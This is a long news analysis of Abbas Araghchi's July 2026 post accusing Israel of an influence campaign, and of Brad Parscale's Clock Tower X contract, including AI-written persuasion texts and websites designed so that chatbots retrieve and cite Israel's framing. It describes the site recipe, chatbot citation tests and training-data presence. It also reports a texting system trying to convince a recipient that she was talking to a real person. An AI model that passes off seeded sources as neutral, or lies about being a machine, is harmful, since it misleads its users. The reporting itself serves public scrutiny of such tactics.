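# Abbas Araghchi's July 2026 accusation that Israel uses US taxpayers' money to silence American critics

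## What Araghchi wrote on 17 July 2026, and the week it came from

On Friday 17 July 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused Israel of tricking the United States government into a war and using American taxpayers' money to silence critics there. He wrote this in a short English post on X and attached a picture of a TIME magazine headline. The article was about Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for President Donald Trump whose firm now does publicity work for the Israeli government.

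Araghchi's post has four sentences. He began, "Americans are being warned of Foreign Influence," and then asked about an "extensive Israeli Campaign", which he said was meant to "bamboozle the U.S. Administration" into what he called an "unwinnable war of choice". He continued, "Even worse: Israel is using US taxpayer dollars to silence any US critics," and ended, "It will all soon unravel." Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, printed the whole post. Shrivastav's *Iran FM Seyed Abbas Araghchi Accuses Israel Of Influencing US Policy*, in India's *Free Press Journal*, described the headline attached to it. *İran Dışişleri Bakanı*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gave all four sentences in Turkish the same day. The versions differ only in capitalization and small details of translation.

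An influence campaign here means an organised effort, hidden or disclosed, in which a government pays to change what people in another country think or do. In the United States, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and materials there, and label what they send out. Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, has registered. Material attacking the Iranian government that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in May carries the required notice that the firm distributes it "on behalf of the State of Israel". Not every Israeli effort has been labelled. OPB's *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (2024) covered a set of websites for young progressive Americans that Israeli researchers and the New York Times had linked to a firm paid by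 Israel's diaspora ministry. The minister denied it.

Israelis have long called their government's public diplomacy abroad *hasbara*, Hebrew for "explaining". Parscale's share of this work chiefly targeted MAGA, the movement behind Trump, named after his slogan "Make America Great Again". When Parscale registered in September 2025, Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) noted that falling support for Israel among younger MAGA voters had particularly alarmed the Israeli government.

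### The war in outline

The war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and US bases in the region, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. A ceasefire followed on 8 April.

In June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum of understanding that was supposed to end the war on all fronts. It gave them 60 days to settle the future of Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions. *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, dates the signing to 18 June. *Irán acusa a Israel de arrastrar a EE.UU* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT's Spanish service, dates it to 17 June, as does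 TIME. Time zones may explain the difference. Araghchi had a stake in the memorandum. A few days before the signing, he argued on Iranian state television that Iran had won the war and that the memorandum was a good deal, according to Axios' *Iranian foreign minister says deal with U.S. "never been closer"* (2026).

The truce held for less than a month before Trump declared it over in the second week of July. On 13 July he announced that the United States would again blockade Iranian ports and would charge ships a 20 percent fee on cargo passing through Hormuz, though he dropped the fee the next day. Arab Center Washington DC's *Washington Policy Weekly*, a digest of American policy on the Middle East, records US strikes on Iran every day from 13 to 19 July. On the 17th, the day of Araghchi's post, Iranian retaliation across the region killed three American service members and left a fourth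 missing.

The 17 August negotiating deadline passed without an agreement, and after a lull the United States bombed Iran's Larak Island at the end of that month, as Responsible Statecraft's *New US strikes on Iran may restart war Trump wants to freeze* (2026) reported. In early December 2026, Araghchi was still foreign minister, Iran was keeping the strait closed and the American blockade remained in place. Araghchi told a Qatari broadcaster that Iran was ready for either war or talks, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

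### From TIME's report to Trump's speech

TIME published its article on the night of Monday 13 July, according to Raw Story's *Rattled White House fears ex-aide took millions for op* (2026). Israeli and Turkish outlets date it to the 14th because it was already Tuesday there. The magazine drew on FARA filings and mostly unnamed officials. According to the summary by Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, the Israeli government had hired Clock Tower X, through the advertising group Havas, to keep young American conservatives on Israel's side. Some people in the Trump administration suspected that the operation had since turned against the president's policy. Soon after the June memorandum, a senior US official had noticed several MAGA influencers posting nearly identical attacks on it. Parscale told TIME that he had never worked against Trump, and called the claim that he was trying to prolong the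 war "completely false".

On 15 July Vice President JD Vance made the same complaint in an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. He said that someone was funding "a literal foreign influence campaign" against the June agreement and that people inside the Israeli government wanted the fighting to continue.

Trump's speech the next evening was about China. In a prime-time address from the White House, *Address to the Nation on Election Security*, Trump (2026) announced the release of intelligence documents. He said they showed that China had acquired 220 million American voter files, that members of the "deep state" had hidden this from him, and that foreign adversaries could break into American voting systems. He also quoted CIA reporting that the Chinese government had looked for American journalists who wrote critically about him, intending to pay them large sums to write more criticism.

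The documents supported much less than this. Jacobson and Sherman (2026), who checked the speech for PolitiFact, found that one of the released papers described the voter data as publicly available for download from commercial websites. China appeared to have downloaded the data in 2022, two years after the election Trump was complaining about. In a report released in March 2021, US intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that China had considered trying to change the outcome but had not gone through with it. One senior intelligence officer dissented and thought China had tried to hurt Trump's chances, mainly through social media and official statements, but even that officer saw no sign of interference with the voting itself. China rejects the accusation, Ali and Rahn (2026) reported in *Donald Trump accuses China of meddling in US elections* for the German broadcaster DW.

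Trump mentioned Iran twice in the speech. He told viewers that the United States was "winning big in Iran", and he read out an assessment that listed Iran, Russia, China and North Korea as adversaries able to compromise American election infrastructure.

Araghchi posted at 09:52 UTC the next morning (5:52 a.m. in Washington), just under nine hours after Trump was due on air. The time can be worked out from the ID number that X assigns to each post.

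### What the words allege, and what they leave to the reader

Araghchi did not say who was warning Americans of "Foreign Influence", but he almost certainly meant Trump. Common Dreams took the line as a reply to Trump's speech, and the hour of the post makes that the natural reading, although Trump spoke of "foreign interference" and never used the phrase "foreign influence". Vance had talked of foreign influence a day earlier, but he was talking about Israel, and Araghchi's "How about" works only as a retort to someone blaming someone other than Israel. Anadolu tied the line to the TIME article and did not mention the speech.

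The accusation is somewhat effective as a retort because Trump had just complained that a foreign government wanted to pay American writers for hostile articles. Three days before, TIME had reported that another foreign government's contractor was paying American influencers for friendly posts.

The verb "bamboozle" implies that a trick worked, and Araghchi applies it to the administration rather than the American public. TIME's reporting partly supports this. The campaign's stated audience was young conservatives, but a senior US intelligence official told the magazine that the paid influencers were trying "to change the President's view, or the views of others around him". The official did not claim that they had succeeded.

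The word is also useful to a diplomat, because if Israel fooled the administration, Trump is more a victim of the war than its author, and Iran can go on dealing with him. Araghchi had used it this way before, in a 2025 post quoted by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based outside Iran. He recalled Trump's promise to end Benjamin Netanyahu's "bamboozling of Obama and Biden" and added that it was not too late to reverse course.

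A "war of choice" is a war that a state starts without having to, unlike a war of necessity such as defence against an attack. Kurdistan24's *Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi Accuses Pro-Israel Lobbies* reports that Araghchi had also used this expression earlier in the same war. "Unwinnable" is a prediction, and it reads like a direct contradiction of "winning big" in the previous night's speech.

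Araghchi did not make clear which decision he meant by "war of choice". The United States went to war in February and went back to war in July. The TIME material on Iran policy starts with the reaction to the June memorandum, so at most it bears on the return to fighting. Araghchi offered no evidence in the post about the February decision, the one most people would think of on reading the phrase.

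Araghchi's first two sentences added little to what the American vice president had already told a podcast audience. The third is his own contribution. He had posed the charge of bamboozling as a question, but he states the charge about taxpayers' money as fact.

The article he attached does not obviously support his claim about US taxpayers' money. Ynetnews, Raw Story and Anadolu Ajansı all summarised TIME's findings, and all three said the money came from the Israeli government, without mentioning American funds. Presumably Araghchi meant that annual US military aid to Israel makes Israeli spending in some sense American spending, but his post does not say so.

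Araghchi's phrase "taxpayer dollars" was well chosen for that week, whether or not his claim about the money was accurate. On 15 July the House of Representatives voted 314 to 104 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that would have cut $3.3 billion in military aid to Israel. The Arab Center counted 103 Democrats in favour of the cut, a record and nearly half of the party's House members. On the same day House Republicans unveiled a $95 billion budget plan, most of it for the war with Iran.

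"To silence any U.S. critics" is the strongest claim in the post and the one furthest from its source. TIME described influencers who received suggested wording in private group chats and were paid according to how many people their posts reached. Such payments don't stop critics from speaking, though enough paid posts might drown them out. Araghchi named no critic who had gone quiet and no method Israel had used to silence anyone, yet the word "any" extends the charge to every American critic. The nearest example from those days is Vance's complaint that an Israel-linked campaign had targeted him personally for his part in the negotiations, though he made it on one of the country's most popular podcasts.

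Araghchi also wrote "It will all soon unravel", but gave no date and no reason for expecting it. "It" could mean the campaign, the war, or the American alliance with Israel. Iranian state television took it to mean the campaign, and Press TV's *Iran says Israeli campaign to steer US into ‘unwinnable’ war* (2026) put the forecast in its headline.

### The Wall Street Journal's report and Araghchi's later remarks

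Neither the White House nor Israeli officials responded immediately, according to Shrivastav. At 9 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday 18 July, the Wall Street Journal published its own investigation into Parscale's work for Israel, *Israel’s $50 Million Experiment to Change U.S. Public Opinion* (Severns, Dawsey and Andrews, 2026). It reported that millions of text messages written with artificial intelligence had reached American phones under a contract worth more than $45 million. Some came from senders called Emma or Sarah, on behalf of a group named Friends for Peace.

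Araghchi was not responding to the Journal, whose article appeared some 39 hours after his post. He cited TIME and wrote nothing about text messages or artificial intelligence. His accusation probably came to be attached to the text messages because the Journal reported on the same man and client as TIME, and Ynetnews' *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) presented the Journal's findings as new details of a single Israeli campaign.

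A search of English-language news found no later comment on the Journal's report by Araghchi or his ministry, though either may have commented in Persian. He did return to the general theme on 31 August, when he wrote that Netanyahu had "suckered" the United States into the war, as L'Orient Today reported. This time he cited Netanyahu himself as evidence, saying he had laughed in Hebrew about the influence he had gained from 1,000 hours of airtime on American networks. In November he told Americans that they and Iran's neighbours were fed up with Israel dragging Washington into "forever wars", in the words of Press TV's *Americans, regional nations sick and tired of Israel duping US* (2026).

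## What Israel paid for, according to the reports and the filings

The Israeli government hired Clock Tower X in the late summer of 2025 for a $6 million campaign. By the time Araghchi wrote his post, the contract's stated value had grown to more than seven times that amount.

Most of what the public knows about the money comes from the firm's FARA filings, which Parscale signs under penalty of perjury. They are good evidence of who paid whom but weaker evidence of what the money bought, since the only description of $31.5 million in one work order is "Digital Advertising". To learn what Americans received, reporters relied on recipients who had kept their messages, on people who worked on the campaign and, in TIME's case, largely on officials who would not be named.

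### From $6 million to $46.5 million

Clock Tower X's contract is with the German branch of Havas, in Frankfurt. *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), which the activist site YAC News drafted with the help of AI, dates the contract to 8 September 2025 and the registration to 18 September. The Forward, a Jewish American newspaper, gives the same registration date, but the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* dates the contract to August.

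The fee was $1.5 million a month, so the first $6 million covered four months' work. Clock Tower X promised 100 original pieces of content a month, most of them for younger audiences, according to Ynet's summary of TIME. It also promised at least 50 million impressions a month (an impression is one appearance of an item on someone's screen). The official purpose was to combat antisemitism. An unnamed Israeli Foreign Ministry official told TIME that the aim was to keep young conservatives on Israel's side, and Parscale confirmed this on the record.

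A December update raised the total to $9 million and set aside the extra $3 million for advertising. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* later reported that Israel had paid the $9 million and recently renewed the contract. In May 2026 the firm filed a statement of its actual receipts and payments. According to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*, the statement showed that Clock Tower X had by then received more than $15 million from Havas on Israel's behalf.

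On 7 June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new work order from Havas that lists seven monthly charges of $4.5 million, from April to October 2026, for a total of $31.5 million. Adding the $15 million already received gives $46.5 million, which is probably the source of the same figure in Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) and fits the Wall Street Journal's "more than $45 million". The sum may be slightly too high. The work order is dated 2 June but includes charges for April and May, so if Havas had already paid for April when Clock Tower X drew up its May statement, April is counted twice.

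The contract was worth $46.5 million, and the documented payments come to about a third of that. EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* (2026) pointed out in November, after the last month on the schedule, that the schedule does not establish how much anyone spent.

TIME's article, Araghchi's source, understated the cost of the campaign. It gave the contract's price as $1.5 million a month, which was the rate of the first contract. That rate had already tripled, according to the June filing.

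Clock Tower X passed about $13 million of the $15 million on to other firms, many of them run by Parscale's political allies. The Intercept put the payments to Sparkfire, which runs the AI text messages, at $6 million, and the Journal put them at $6.5 million by mid-May. Just under $5 million went to Portman Road Strategies, a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, for ad placement, consulting and polling. A subsidiary of the conservative broadcaster Salem Media received over $500,000, and a software company called Three Tech received a little less than that. Of the 18 people on Clock Tower X's team, 14 worked for another of Shields's companies, Convergence Media.

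The text messages account for roughly two fifths of the money Clock Tower X is known to have received. The $45 million in the Journal's report, as Ynet summarised it, is the value of the whole contract, not just the texts. The texts' share may have grown since May, but the June work order has no breakdown that would show this.

### The text messages

Americans began receiving the texts in November 2025. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* documented dozens of them, some in Spanish, sent from four numbers to people across the country. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military involvement in the Middle East.

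Its fullest example is a conversation with Jessica, a mother in Alabama. On the evening of 7 January 2026 she got a text from "John with Friends for Peace". The sender said the group was collecting views on Israel, asked if she had a moment to chat, and told her how to stop the messages. Jessica calls herself America First and doubts the value of the American relationship with Israel. She wondered whether she would regret answering, and the sender offered her a "listening ear".

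Jessica mentioned that she got much of her news from X. The sender replied that networks of accounts were pretending to be civilians in Gaza, that a lot of the content was fake, and that she should check her sources. The sender then linked to a YouTube video that described bombs, starvation and collapsed buildings in Gaza as "all fabricated content". The video was from Allies for Peace, a channel Clock Tower X had created in late October, about two weeks before the texting began. Over three days the sender also tried to persuade Jessica that both countries profited from the alliance.

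Other recipients described much the same sequence, with senders using different names. "Matt" asked a woman named Chantel where she got her information about Gaza. Nate, a Californian, refused to talk until "Tom" gave his sources, and Tom sent him to Allyvia, another Clock Tower X website.

These people wrote in the name of organisations that do not appear to exist. The senders first used "Partners in Peace", which is also the name of a real partnership between the National Collegiate Honors Council and the Nobel Peace Center. They switched to "Friends for Peace" in mid-December, after confused recipients started telephoning the council. When the Journal asked Parscale whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation, he answered, "What do you define as a real organization?"

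At first it was unclear whether a machine was writing the messages. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, noticed that some replies summarised the recipient's last message and then seemed to draw on a list of prepared questions and comments. She thought this could be a fairly simple chatbot, or a person choosing from suggested replies. The May filing and the Journal's reporting later identified the company involved as Sparkfire, which calls its product "the flywheel". An AI writes personalised messages, the conversation is analysed, and Sparkfire stores the results and uses them to choose what to send that person next.

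The artist Beth Surdut told the Journal that when she answered the texts in June, the replies reworded everything she wrote. When she said she did not think she was talking to a real person, the sender tried to convince her that she was. Sparkfire says that human team members take part throughout and deal directly with recipients. That may be true, but it seems unlikely that people could do much of the writing in a campaign of millions of texts.

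Some of what recipients say goes back to Israel. Parscale said one aim was to find out what worries people most about the country, counter those concerns, and report the responses to the Israeli government. His contract also calls for monthly "audience segmentation and sentiment analysis" (dividing the public into groups and measuring how each feels about Israel). Neither description makes clear whether Israeli officials see individual conversations or only totals.

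Sparkfire advertises a "45 percent conversion rate", which would mean it persuades nearly half of the people it talks to. The figure presumably counts only people who replied, and it doesn't show whether they still held the new opinion a week later.

The texts are legally vulnerable because they lack the FARA label known as a "conspicuous statement". The YouTube channel and the websites carry one, but John's opening message to Jessica did not. In one conversation that Responsible Statecraft reviewed, the sender did acknowledge the support of Clock Tower X and Israel. A lawyer who specialises in FARA told the magazine anonymously that the label belonged in the texts themselves. The lawyer expected the Justice Department, if it acted at all, to send the firm a letter asking it to comply.

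Clock Tower X also sends emails, and these do follow the rule. In messages filed at the end of June (Clock Tower X, 2026), it greets recipients by first name, includes the notice about the State of Israel in capitals, and urges people to "hit the forward button right now". It also asks supporters to repeat the campaign's points to family, neighbours and colleagues, who then hear them from someone they know, quite possibly without the notice.

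### Websites written for chatbots

The original contract calls for websites that will "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the type of language model behind ChatGPT, and the phrase means that a chatbot's answers about Israel should draw on Israel's account.

Chatbots can draw on web pages they find by searching when someone asks a question, and on pages they were trained on beforehand. Parscale's team worked mainly on search. According to Axios, he believed that AI systems were relying mostly on anti-Israel material. His team worked with Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which his firm invests, to create nine websites meant to suit the way such systems choose their sources. The team also built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best. The Washington Examiner counted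 11 sites, among them Paxpoint on Israel's commitment to peace, Fact Signal for fact-checks, Justorium on law, and a newer one called Truth About Iran.

Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, denies that this amounts to persuading an AI. He says it only makes the client's facts "eligible" for retrieval. That is a reasonable description of the technique, but the client still chooses the facts.

A page on Allyvia that Clock Tower X filed on 30 June shows what the recipe produces. Its subject is the description of Gaza as an "open-air prison". It opens with a question that a user might well type, about what the phrase means, and answers it with a definition. Short headed sections follow, with bulleted lists and numbered references. The tone is mild, unlike that of the firm's emails about hitting the forward button. The page acknowledges that Gazans live under severe restrictions and explains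 why critics use the phrase before it calls the label misleading. The references include an explainer by the Israeli army and an article on Paxpoint, which is also a Clock Tower X site.

Whether chatbots cite the sites depends on who tested them and when. Axios asked ChatGPT a question about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, tried ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in the weeks after the Iran war began and could not get any of them to cite the network. Anthropic told the paper that Claude finds pages through outside search services, so results can change from one moment to the next, and that it reviews cases where low-quality sources get through.

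By July, Parscale's results looked better. Drop Site News asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. The Journal found that chatbots sometimes shared links to Allyvia. Parscale's team had already told Axios that it was "seeing success", but would not release data.

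These findings don't really conflict, because different systems search in different ways and Drop Site's question was close to the subject Allyvia exists to write about. The disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis concluded that the effort was working, but the test shows only that the pages can reach the answer. Perplexity might have said yes without Allyvia, and a handful of questions from journalists cannot show how often ordinary users meet these sites. According to Drop Site News, most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, which fits the idea that Clock Tower X built them for machines.

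The training route is harder to trace. Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages from which AI developers take training data. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* reports that seven of Clock Tower X's sites appear 294 times in the archive's July index. That is a tiny fraction of the archive's billions of pages, and developers filter what they take. But a model may repeat a claim it learned in training without naming a source, in which case its users would not see the notice at the foot of the original page.

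The sites covered the war with Iran as well as antisemitism. Shaw (2026) reported in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, for the investigative site Sludge, that they were publishing articles on the war within days of the first strikes in February. One said that Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes. Others presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights and tied anti-war protesters to funding networks linked to the Chinese Communist Party. These articles are the best-documented connection between the Clock Tower X contract and the war Araghchi was writing about, because the firm filed them itself. But they defend a war that had already begun, so they don't support the idea that the campaign led the United States into it.

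### Influencers and Salem Media

The evidence is thinner on influencers, the part of the campaign that TIME's report made famous. Three unnamed people familiar with the operation described it to TIME in a passage that Common Dreams quoted. They said the group chats, with their suggested wording for posts on X, Instagram and TikTok, were part of an operation run through a network of firms overseen by Parscale or by companies he owned or created. Pay depended on engagement (likes, replies and shares) as well as reach, which gave influencers a reason to spread the wording whether or not they believed it.

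One participant, Eyal Yakoby, who has a following on X, spoke under his own name. He told TIME that he had received money to fight antisemitism online and that nobody had ever paid him to promote a view he did not already hold. He called the arrangement "more like a collaboration". His account confirms the payments but not the group chats or the scripts.

Parscale told the Journal that he had not hired influencers for Israel. He is an investor in Influentable, a company that pays influencers for posts. His denial and TIME's account could both be true if other firms did the hiring, though the three unnamed people placed him at the head of the network. The filings don't settle this because they record payments by Israel and its registered agents to companies that influencers own, but not what the payments were for. In one case, an Israeli contractor paid two evangelical influencers' company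 $4,500 for "strategic marketing promotion". The claim that influencers attacked the June memorandum on instructions comes from officials whom TIME did not name, and Parscale denies it.

Parscale's contract with Havas promised the "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties and aligned distribution channels". Salem owns one of the largest conservative talk-radio and podcast networks in the United States, with hosts such as Hugh Hewitt, Scott Jennings and the president's daughter-in-law Lara Trump. Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer, so he was in effect selling a foreign government access to his employer. Salem's vice president for communications also registered as a foreign agent for Israel a month after taking that job, as The Intercept found from her LinkedIn profile and the filings.

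Salem and Parscale replied that they do not pay hosts to say anything in particular about Israel and that the money went on online advertising. Salem's chief executive, David Santrella, said the hosts had built their careers on "saying exactly what they think". The only payments to Salem that reporters found in the May filing are the roughly $500,000 for advertisements, which is consistent with the company's account. Many of the hosts supported Israel long before Parscale had a contract, so no one can tell from their broadcasts whether the clause had any effect. Its wording is still awkward for the company, because "narrative messaging" in a network's "properties" sounds like more than buying ad space. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, asked how a registered foreign agent could be running the country's second-largest conservative talk network.

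### Other contractors, and what came after July

Parscale's firm has the largest known contract but is one of at least six companies that Israel hired for this kind of work in the year before the Journal's report. Nick Cleveland-Stout, who studies foreign influence at the Quincy Institute, told the newspaper that Israel was on course to spend more than any other country on influence efforts known to the American government, a ranking that excludes secret spending.

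Some other contractors targeted different audiences. Show Faith by Works planned a campaign of more than $3 million aimed at Christians in the American Southwest. It planned to use "geofencing", which sends advertisements to phones inside a chosen area, such as the grounds of a megachurch. The group's founder has since said that it put most of the budget into a mobile museum instead. Bridges Partners ran a separate influencer campaign, which The Forward uncovered in FARA filings. On the left, the founder of the Instagram page Jews of NY has a marketing company with an Israeli contract for work that includes managing influencers and talent.

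Piro, an American advertising company, has taken the chatbot method further than Parscale did. It runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like a think tank and published more than 100 articles in its first month. Each headline is a question, such as why people see Israel as the aggressor, and no article names an author. For *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media ran three of the articles through a detection tool, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. The site also has a file that makes it easier for language models to read. Piro's filings include Havas invoices for $900,000 and $100,000. Every page carries the FARA notice, so Israel again disclosed the operation, but a chatbot's user has little reason to open the page and scroll down to the notice.

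Clock Tower X kept filing material despite the publicity. A U.S. Department of Justice list shows 16 batches from the firm in July, including one on 28 July, the day Drop Site published its investigation. An email that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 9 August advises readers how to correct friends who "repeat biased narratives" about Israel. The incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has an entry titled *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, but a machine wrote it from press reports and it is not an official inquiry.

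In the autumn, Drop Site linked two people registered under Clock Tower X to the Senate campaign of Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican. It reported that one was a campaign spokesperson and that both worked for Convergence Media, a vendor to the campaign. A Rogers spokesperson had said in June that the first person was not on the campaign's staff. EconoTimes noted that the filings tie the two people to Israel's project but do not show that Israel paid for or directed any work for Rogers.

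On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, a company called Starboard filed papers for a new $500,000 Israeli influence campaign. Shaw (2026) reported in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* that the company runs a network of conservative news sites and has taken payments from Trump's joint fundraising committee. In July, an Israeli official had told TIME that the government was "pissed" at Parscale, whose firm also has ties to Trump, because opinion had only got worse.

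## Iran's case, and its record of addressing Americans

By July 2026, Araghchi had been telling Americans for months that they were paying for a war only Israel wanted. His post about Parscale repeated this message and attached a new article.

### The argument

The Iranian government maintains that Israel forced the war on both Iran and the United States. Eghtesad Online's *Araqchi Highlights Economic Impact of US Support for Israel* (2026), from an Iranian business site, quotes a post of 19 March in which Araghchi called it a "war of choice, imposed on both Iranians and Americans". On this view, the United States had no reason to fight, because Iran had not attacked it and American voters had asked for fewer foreign wars. Israel would gain from a weaker Iran, while Americans would fund the war through their taxes, pay more for fuel and lose soldiers.

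Iranian officials can draw on plenty of Israeli and American material to support this. Netanyahu campaigned openly against the nuclear deal that Barack Obama brokered in 2015, and in August 2026 he dismissed any prospect of a new one, as L'Orient Today noted. On 31 March the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, shared an Israeli television report that no Israeli soldiers would join an American ground operation in Iran. He added the hashtag "#Israelfirst", according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's Ghalibaf taunts US with "#Israelfirst" post* (2026). In July Vance complained that people in the Israeli government wanted the fighting to go on, which came close to conceding Iran's point, at least for the period after the June memorandum. Polling also found that 61 percent of Americans disapproved of the war, according to *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study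 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The argument is weakest on what the United States stood to gain from the war. When a congressman asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about rising petrol and food prices, Hegseth asked in return "what the cost is of an Iranian nuclear bomb". Araghchi says that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful, but Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, and civilian programmes need no more than 5 percent. Readers who believe him about the programme will see no American interest in the war, but those who doubt him can think the war was a mistake without thinking it was fought only for Israel.

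Araghchi's complaint about a double standard is easier to support. In March, Trump called Iran "a country based on disinformation". By then his administration had closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, as Tuquero (2026) reported for PolitiFact. In July, Trump warned Americans about China while his former campaign manager, Parscale, was working for Israel. But the US government had not overlooked Israel entirely. US law had required Parscale to file the contracts that reporters were reading, and the vice president had complained about Israel's campaign before Araghchi did.

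### Posts written for American voters

Araghchi was already attacking Israel's paid publicity before the war. "We don't pay people to lie on social media. That's what Israel does," he wrote, according to Iran Daily's *Araghchi raps Israel’s social media push to sway US public opinion*. The Iranian state newspaper dates the post only to a Monday, which was probably in October 2025. He was responding to a Quincy Institute report that Israel was paying 14 to 18 influencers around $7,000 per post in the Bridges Partners campaign.

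Once the fighting began, Araghchi wrote mostly about money. On 9 March he said that Iran did not want to harm "ordinary Americans". He blamed "Israel and its dupes in Washington" for more expensive petrol and mortgages and for losses in 401(k)s, the retirement accounts in which many Americans hold shares. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed the post in *Iran says it ‘does not want to harm ordinary Americans’* (2026). Ten days later he predicted a "trillion-dollar 'Israel First tax'" and told Americans to thank Netanyahu and "his lackeys in Congress" for it. On 27 March Araghchi (2026) wrote that "Netanyahu gambled with American taxpayer dollars and American lives" and that retirees in particular would pay for it. In mid-May he wrote about the national debt and overdue car loans, in a post that the news site Spill (2026) reproduced.

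Many of these posts could pass for an American candidate's. "America First" is Trump's slogan, and "Israel First" is an American insult for politicians who seem to put Israel's interests ahead of their own country's. Araghchi uses both phrases to tell Trump's voters that the war has betrayed them. On 31 March he wrote, "Nothing says 'America First' like launching a war for a foreign regime," in a post quoted by the Indian site Lokmat Times. With such posts, he was competing with Parscale for the same young conservatives.

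Araghchi nearly always blames Netanyahu. In his 31 August post about Netanyahu's remarks in Hebrew, he also called him a "serpent" who in English "praises POTUS' [the US president's] leadership". As in July, Trump comes across as being fooled. Araghchi was harsher on the American side in his 31 March post. He drew on a press report about a possible defence-related investment connected with Hegseth and accused unnamed people of trying to profit as young soldiers died.

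Araghchi often cites American journalism alongside his claims. This makes sense because many Americans trust the Washington Post, while few would take the Iranian foreign minister's word. His trillion-dollar post cited a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was asking for more than $200 billion, but the trillion-dollar figure was his own. In July he likewise cited TIME's report and added the claim about taxpayers' money himself.

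Other Iranian leaders also address Americans directly. President Masoud Pezeshkian gave an interview to the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson in July 2025 and later published an open letter asking the American public whose interests the war served. Iran makes this kind of criticism openly, and it is ordinary wartime diplomacy.

### What the war had cost

Araghchi made his most specific claim about money on 1 May 2026. "The Pentagon is lying," he wrote. He said Netanyahu's gamble had directly cost the United States $100 billion, "four times what is claimed", and that indirect costs were "FAR higher". He put the monthly bill for each American household at $500 and ended, "Israel First always means America Last."

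Two days earlier the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, had told the House Armed Services Committee that the war had cost about $25 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Israel First, America Last'* (2026) points out that Araghchi gave no breakdown or method for his figure. He probably wanted the highest number he could defend.

Even so, he had good reason to call the official figure too low. Hurst conceded that it did not fully cover damage to American bases overseas. American officials told CBS News privately that the true direct cost was nearer $50 billion, mostly because of the price of replacing munitions. The Pentagon values each missile at its original price, but a new one may cost much more. The United States had fired over 1,000 each of JASSM and Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot interceptors. Replacing them would cost roughly $4 million apiece, or about $12 billion in total.

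The highest outside estimate comes near Araghchi's. Linda Bilmes, a Harvard public finance expert who co-wrote a well-known study of the Iraq war's cost, put spending at about $2 billion a day during active combat, or about $80 billion over the roughly 40 days of main fighting. She also said she was certain the full bill would reach $1 trillion. Her estimates support the size of the "Israel First tax", though not the name.

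His figure of $500 a month per household is less reliable. Spread over two months and about 130 million American households, $100 billion in direct costs comes to roughly $385 a month each. That leaves only $115 for the indirect costs, which he had just called far higher than the direct ones. He may have meant the $500 to cover only higher prices, but he did not say so, and no independent economist has confirmed the figure.

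The meaning of "taxpayer dollars" is clear in these posts, because American taxpayers pay for American missiles regardless of who persuaded their government to fire them. In July Araghchi applied the same phrase to Israel's publicity budget, where its meaning is much less clear.

### How state media passed it on

Press TV, Iran's English-language state broadcaster, reported the July post on the day it appeared. Araghchi had asked "How about" the Israeli campaign, but Press TV reported him as stating that Israel "is running" one. Neither the report's headline nor its summary mentions taxpayers' money.

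The Russian outlet RT en Español was quicker, publishing less than two hours after Araghchi posted, and its summary was more careful. It referred to a "supposed" Israeli-financed campaign and described the target as American opinion on the agreement with Iran, which is closer to TIME's findings than Araghchi's wording is.

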